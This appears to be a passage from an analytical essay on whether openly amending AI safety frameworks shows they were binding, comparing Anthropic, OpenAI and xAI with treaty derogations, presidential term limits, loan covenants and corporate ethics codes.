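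Other pressures made pauses more likely with or without a clause. In August, American lawmakers were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Models were also becoming more capable very quickly, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave in September as the first of two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's delays probably made Anthropic's November delay less risky too, because a company loses less ground by waiting when its main rival has also had to wait.

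These pressures also make it hard to compare Anthropic before and after the deletion. Its commitment to pause never stopped a model, and within nine months of deleting it the company had paused twice. But by the summer of 2026 its models were much more capable and had broken into other people's systems, so it had far stronger reasons to pause than before. The later pauses therefore don't show that the commitment had discouraged pausing. The commitment could plausibly have had that effect, because admitting under the old policy that a model had crossed a threshold could have led to a halt of unknown length, whereas Anthropic can now choose a delay it knows it can accept.

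Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary restraint. Ortutay reports that he wants to slow AI development by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This resembles the kind of rule that Anthropic deleted, except that it would apply to every company and no company could amend it. It also fits Anthropic's argument in February that such rules make sense only for the whole industry.

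In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) also writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He may well mean it, but the statement contains no threshold or test, so nobody outside the company could show that Anthropic had broken its word.

Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. If the company adds them to the RSP, the new clauses will require little change at first, since they will describe what it already does. January could be a better test. If Anthropic has not reached its new security standard by then and a competitor is about to release a stronger model, the company will have to choose between extending the delay and lowering the standard.

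### Goals that Anthropic never promised to meet

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is even softer, because its goals are nonbinding and the company grades its own progress. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that the company replaced a provision that could have prevented a release with one that only documents it. When Anthropic completes or meaningfully modifies a goal, it keeps the old wording in its public archive.

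The archive weakens the argument from amendment. Anthropic has set up a system for openly revising goals that it says do not bind it, so a company's willingness to revise a text in public does not by itself show that the text was binding. A wish to avoid accusations of breach does not explain the system well, since missing a nonbinding goal is not a breach. A partial exception is Anthropic's promise to try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't achieve it. The company may just want readers to be able to trust its records.

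If Anthropic archives every meaningful change, it will record a change to a goal nobody cared about as reliably as a change to one that guided a whole team. An open change is then no evidence of whether the goal had any force.

The archive is more useful for judging how well the goals predict what Anthropic does. Readers can check whether Anthropic usually completes its goals or makes them easier as deadlines approach. A good record would make the Roadmap a helpful guide to the company's plans, although Anthropic could also get one by choosing easy goals. It finished its goal on finding jailbreaks about three months early, which could mean that the Roadmap is a reliable guide or that the goal was easy. If Anthropic weakened a difficult goal shortly before the deadline, that would show that its plans or abilities had fallen short, but not that it had escaped an obligation.

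Anthropic would give stronger evidence that it takes the goals seriously if it left a difficult goal unchanged and publicly reported missing it. Changing the goal beforehand would probably attract less criticism, so a company that reported the failure instead would be accepting the original wording as the standard for its work.

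## Amending versus ignoring rules in treaties, constitutions and companies

AI developers have had safety frameworks only since 2023, and have amended them too few times to show whether developers that amend a rule openly usually took it more seriously than those that ignore one. Governments, presidents and corporate borrowers have faced a similar choice between amending a rule and ignoring it far more often, and researchers have counted their choices.

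### Exceptions that confirm a rule

In the early 1980s the United States backed rebels against Nicaragua's government, and mines were laid in Nicaraguan waters. Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, which decided *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. An American reservation prevented the Court from applying the United Nations Charter directly, so it had to decide whether customary law also prohibited the use of force. Customary law consists of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. States use force fairly often, so it is hard to show that their practice supports a rule against it.

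The Court replied in paragraph 186 that practice doesn't have to be perfect, as long as states generally follow the rule and departures from it count as breaches. If a state defends an apparent breach by appealing to exceptions within the rule, this serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails. The United States' only legal justification was such an exception, collective self-defence against an armed attack, and the Court rejected it.

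Paragraph 186 is about exceptions that the rule already contains, so it supports the argument from amendment less than it seems to. An amendment is closer to the case the Court discussed in paragraph 207, where a state claims a new right or an unprecedented exception. If other states accept such a claim in principle, the rule may start to change. By this reasoning, Anthropic would have confirmed its old pause commitment if it had used the escape clause, but it replaced the commitment in version 3.0. OpenAI read its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex narrowly, but it at least acknowledged that the framework applied to the release. xAI did not even do that when it released a coding model far above the company's own limit on dishonesty.

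Confirming a rule also shows little about restraint, because the Court was asking whether the rule existed, not whether it had restrained the United States. A state can confirm that a rule exists while doing most of what the rule forbids.

The Court also looked beyond what states said about their own sincerity. The Charter requires a state acting in self-defence to report this immediately to the Security Council. Customary law does not, but the Court said that a missing report could help to show whether the state itself believed it was acting in self-defence. Similarly, a developer that relied on an escape clause but skipped the required notice would give outsiders a reason to doubt its explanation.

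### Governments that suspend rights formally

Three major human rights treaties let governments suspend, or "derogate from", certain rights during an emergency. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a derogating government must tell the UN secretary-general which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension will end. It may never suspend the bans on torture and slavery. Derogating uses an escape clause rather than amending a rule, but it also raises the question of whether following a formal procedure is evidence that a commitment was binding, because a government in a crisis could violate the treaty without telling anyone.

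Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), studied which governments formally derogate from human rights treaties during emergencies. They collected notices of derogation from the Covenant and from the European and American human rights conventions, and used US State Department reports to identify emergencies, including ones that governments had not declared. Counting each country once per year, they found 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a country had an emergency and could have derogated. Governments did so in 228 of them, or 19%.

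Stable democracies were more likely to derogate, and so were countries whose courts could rule on the actions of the executive. The study's main model implies that the odds of derogating were about 2.5 times as high for stable democracies as for other countries, and about twice as high for countries with such courts. The combination mattered most:

| Type of country | Odds of derogating, compared with the first row |
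|---|---|
| Stable democracy, courts can review the executive | 1 |
| Not a stable democracy, courts can review the executive | 0.45 |
| Not a stable democracy, courts cannot | 0.27 |
| Stable democracy, courts cannot | 0.14 |

The estimates in the last two rows are too imprecise to rank. The study also recorded whether courts had the power of review, but not whether they used it. Even so, elections without such courts don't seem to have made governments more likely to derogate.

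Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that governments derogate to gain time and reduce criticism from voters and judges at home. A government that voters and judges can't hold to account has little need to derogate, because it can violate the treaty without consequences. This is good evidence for one premise of the argument from amendment, that those who consider a rule empty tend to ignore it.

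It also supports the cover reading, since these governments derogate to protect themselves. The two readings are compatible here because a court can reject the protection. After the September 2001 attacks, the United Kingdom derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects. Britain's highest court and the European Court of Human Rights later held the derogation invalid because it applied only to foreigners. A developer that interprets an escape clause too broadly may be criticized, but usually no court will review its decision.

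The odds in the table allow a rough estimate of how much a derogation should change someone's mind. Suppose that a stable democracy with strong courts has a 30% chance of derogating in an emergency. By the odds in the third row, a country with neither feature then has a chance of about 10%. If someone thought a country equally likely to be either type and then learned that it had derogated, they should raise the probability that it was the accountable type from 50% to about 75%. If it had not derogated, the probability would fall only to about 44%. But a derogation is evidence about the government's accountability, and only indirectly about whether the treaty restrained it.

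The study can't show what the other governments did in the 81% of cases without a derogation. Presumably some respected the rights in question and others quietly violated them. Similarly, an AI company that gives no formal notice of a change to its safety framework could be following the framework or ignoring it.

A derogation does not prove good faith. Algeria derogated in 17 of the years counted and Sudan in 14. Hafner-Burton and colleagues acknowledge that insincere governments can derogate without consequences, and found that autocracies were especially likely to keep derogations in place for a long time. Stable democracies with strong courts did so mainly when they faced extreme violence. The notices are limited evidence of sincerity, because most named the suspended rights and gave an end date, whoever sent them.

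The pattern may not hold in every emergency. *Pandemic Pass?* reports that derogations during the COVID-19 pandemic did not fit the earlier finding about democracies. Guatemala filed 18 derogations and Peru filed 17. This may be because governments had little to lose by announcing restrictions that much of the world was also adopting. If so, a formal notice was weaker evidence of accountability than it would be in an ordinary crisis.

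### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits are a harder test because they require a powerful person to give up power. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 occasions since 2000, across 106 countries, when a president's final permitted term was due to end. They found sixty attempts to get around the limit, including a few meant to benefit a past or future president. None of the sixty involved a president simply ignoring the constitution.

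| Main strategy | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

(Elsewhere in the same article, the success rate for delayed elections is about two-thirds. With only three cases, neither figure means much.)

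Versteeg and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found nine leaders who ignored their constitutions outright, from Costa Rica in 1870 to Eritrea in 1993. They attribute the shift away from this practice to a new kind of authoritarian ruler, who usually comes to power through elections and relies on courts, parties and a constitution to appear legitimate.

The forty attempts at amendment may show that the limits constrained these presidents, who would otherwise have stayed in office without seeking an amendment. Or the presidents may have meant to stay whatever the text said, and tried to amend it because this would give their plans, in the article's words, "the most solid legal footing".

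China fits the second reading. According to Versteeg and colleagues, its government routinely violates the constitution's guarantee of free speech and has never bothered to amend it. But in 2018, when Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying beyond ten years, the legislature removed the term limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour. They explain the difference by the clarity of the two clauses. People can argue about what free speech covers, but anyone can count to ten. The Chinese government therefore amended one clause and ignored the other without necessarily feeling more bound by the first. (China is not among the sixty cases, because Xi's term had not yet ended.)

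The failures favour the first reading. About 40% of the attempts to amend failed, usually because of popular resistance. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the legislature. In Zambia, President Chiluba had a bill drafted to remove the term limit but withdrew his support the day before it was due in parliament, when he realised it might lose. The text mattered because presidents who wanted to stay had to ask in public, which gave their opponents a date and a proposal to organise against.

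Courts did much less to stop these attempts, and in 30% of the successful cases they helped the president stay. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped an attempt, when it blocked President Uribe's second amendment in 2010. Uribe had won an extra term four years earlier through a similar amendment. He was willing to amend the term limit both times, but it stopped him only once, so his willingness to amend doesn't by itself show whether the limit was binding.

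A president's decision to amend a term limit rather than ignore it is stronger evidence that the limit constrains him when the amendment might fail. Suppose he thinks an amendment has a 60% chance of passing, and that he would lose the same amount whether he failed by amending or by refusing to leave. He will choose to amend only if he thinks refusing would work less than 60% of the time, so his choice implies that he sees at least a 40% chance that the limit would defeat him if he ignored it. If he is certain the amendment will pass, his choice implies only that he sees some advantage, possibly tiny, in having the law on his side.

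The assumption about losses is probably wrong for many presidents, because those who refuse to leave may end up in prison or exile. But a president who amends the rule to avoid prison is also responding to a rule that someone can enforce. The calculation is least reliable for presidents who overestimate their popularity, as some of those who failed presumably did.

On most of the 234 occasions, nobody tried to evade the limit. Some of these presidents may have left because they were tired or unpopular, and others because the constitution required it. A term limit that a president obeys without complaint leaves no amendment to study, although it may have been more binding than any limit in the table.

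### Borrowers who renegotiate before they breach

Corporate loans usually contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet until it repays the money. A covenant might limit the borrower's debt to four times its annual earnings. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can typically demand immediate repayment, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. A borrower that expects to exceed the limit therefore has a strong reason to ask the lender to raise it first.

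Denis and Wang (2014), in *Debt covenant renegotiations and creditor control rights*, studied a large sample of renegotiated private loans from 1996 to 2011. They report that borrowers and lenders often renegotiated covenants even when the borrower had not violated any, and that most of the changes loosened the covenants, by economically large amounts. Whether the parties renegotiated a covenant depended partly on how close the borrower was to its limit.

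In Luneva's (2025) random sample of US companies' loan contracts, 28.9% had a covenant amended at least once, and about 70% of the amendments came within a year of the loan. The borrower had already violated at least one covenant in 57.4% of cases when the amendment was made, and had violated none in the other 42.6%.

Loans suit the old-text test because the original limit and the borrower's later accounts are both numerical. Suppose a borrower has debts of 3.8 times its earnings, and its lender raises the limit from 4 to 5. A year later, the ratio is 4.6. The borrower would have breached the old covenant, so the amendment protected it. If the ratio had been 3.7, the amendment would not have affected whether the borrower was in breach. A researcher can repeat this comparison for as many loans as the data allow.

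The test has a weakness, because conduct that would have breached the old limit doesn't prove that the borrower would have breached it if the limit had stayed in place. The borrower may have reached 4.6 only because the lender allowed it to. Under the old limit, it might have borrowed less and stayed at 3.9.

Denis and Wang also found that borrowers' later investment and financing were strongly associated with the changes to their covenants, which suggests that the limits had been restricting them. The association could also arise because lenders loosen covenants for companies that are about to expand for other reasons, but even then the borrower needed permission.

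Outsiders could also check whether an AI developer's behaviour changed after it loosened a clause. This check is less useful if the developer had already broken the clause, as xAI had done with its limit on dishonesty.

Loans also show why the absence of an amendment is poor evidence that a clause is not binding. About 71% of the contracts in Luneva's sample never had a covenant amended, but the borrowers could not ignore their covenants, because the lender could have demanded repayment if they had. Many of these borrowers probably stayed within their limits, either easily or by giving up something they wanted.

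For loan covenants, the argument that amending a rule shows it was binding is almost trivially correct. Borrowers ask for looser covenants because breaking the existing ones could ruin them. But this was already clear from the contract, so the amendment adds little evidence about whether the covenant was binding. It is more useful as evidence of which covenants were restricting the borrower.

### Companies that leave their promises in place

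Public promises by companies resemble safety frameworks more closely than treaties or constitutions do, because a company often writes the promise itself and can abandon it without anyone's consent. For example, when a company announces that it will buy back some of its own shares, investors usually welcome the news, but the announcement does not normally oblige the company to buy any.

The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac showed in 2001 that some large American companies announced share buyback programmes and then did not carry them out. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. These companies did not need to amend their announcements and could leave them on the record. Similarly, several signatories of the White House commitments left their promises in place without showing that they had kept them.

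The ethics code of Enron, an American energy company, restricted executives' outside dealings with the company. In 1999 the board formally waived this restriction so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. The partnerships helped hide the company's financial problems until it collapsed in 2001.

Enron's directors formally voted to waive the restriction in the code instead of ignoring it. Fastow needed their approval, so the code had some force. But investors who read the code would have had little idea that the restriction no longer protected them. A formal waiver is weak evidence of restraint when the people who grant it have no strong reason to refuse.

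Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires public companies to promptly disclose waivers of their ethics codes for senior officers. In a 2010 study of compliance, the legal scholar Usha Rodrigues and the finance scholar Mike Stegemoller found that companies very rarely disclosed waivers. This could be because executives were behaving well, but a company can also avoid disclosure by deciding that a transaction doesn't need a waiver, or by writing a code under which the board's approval is enough.

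California's disclosure law for AI developers also leaves room for reinterpretation, since a developer has no change to publish if it decides that its existing policy already allows what it wants to do. A law that makes open amendment more burdensome than reinterpretation may reduce the number of amendments without increasing compliance.

### Conditions that make an amendment informative

A public amendment is stronger evidence that a rule was binding when someone outside can enforce the rule, outsiders can see both its text and the conduct it covers, and the attempt to amend it might fail. Treaties, constitutions and companies meet these conditions to different degrees.

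| Rule | Outside enforcer | Visibility | Chance that a formal change fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights treaties | Domestic courts in some countries, and international bodies | Public notices, but governments can hide abuses | Courts can reject a derogation |
| Presidential term limits | Mainly the public, rarely courts | Very high | About 40% for amendments |
| Loan covenants | The lender | High for the lender | The lender can refuse |
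| Company ethics codes | Limited | Low when companies don't disclose waivers | Usually low, because the board decides |
| AI safety frameworks | Limited, and recent | Uneven | No public record of a refusal |

An outside enforcer makes it risky to ignore a rule. Without one, a developer can ignore its own limit, as xAI did, even though xAI's limit was as easy to check as a presidential term limit. California's attorney general is now an enforcer of sorts, though the penalties are small. An amendment may show only that the developer respects the statute, much as a derogation may show only that a government respects its courts.

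If outsiders can easily see a breach, a developer has a reason to amend the rule first, as China's government did with its term limit, even if it never took the rule seriously. Visible conduct therefore makes amendments more common, but not always better evidence that the rule was binding. A visible record of the text helps by letting outsiders apply the old-text test.

AI safety frameworks only partly meet this condition, because developers often change clauses without clearly saying so. Outsiders also can't see much of the conduct the frameworks cover, such as security work.

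AI safety frameworks do worst on the chance that a proposed change will be rejected. Lenders, voters and courts can refuse a change because they have interests of their own, but a change to a safety framework usually needs approval only from inside the company. Directors may well refuse some proposals, or staff may drop them because they expect a refusal, but no developer has published an example of either.

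This makes a developer's amendment more like Xi's than Chiluba's. If its leaders were confident of approval, their decision to amend shows only that they preferred amending the clause to ignoring it, and both could have been easy. Even Anthropic's long work on version 3.0 doesn't suggest that anyone was likely to stop the change.

A developer could give an independent body a veto over any loosening of its framework, so that a proposed loosening would have a real chance of failing. This would be similar to the manner-and-form rule that required a referendum in New South Wales. The body would need members who were willing to use the veto and whom the developer couldn't easily replace.
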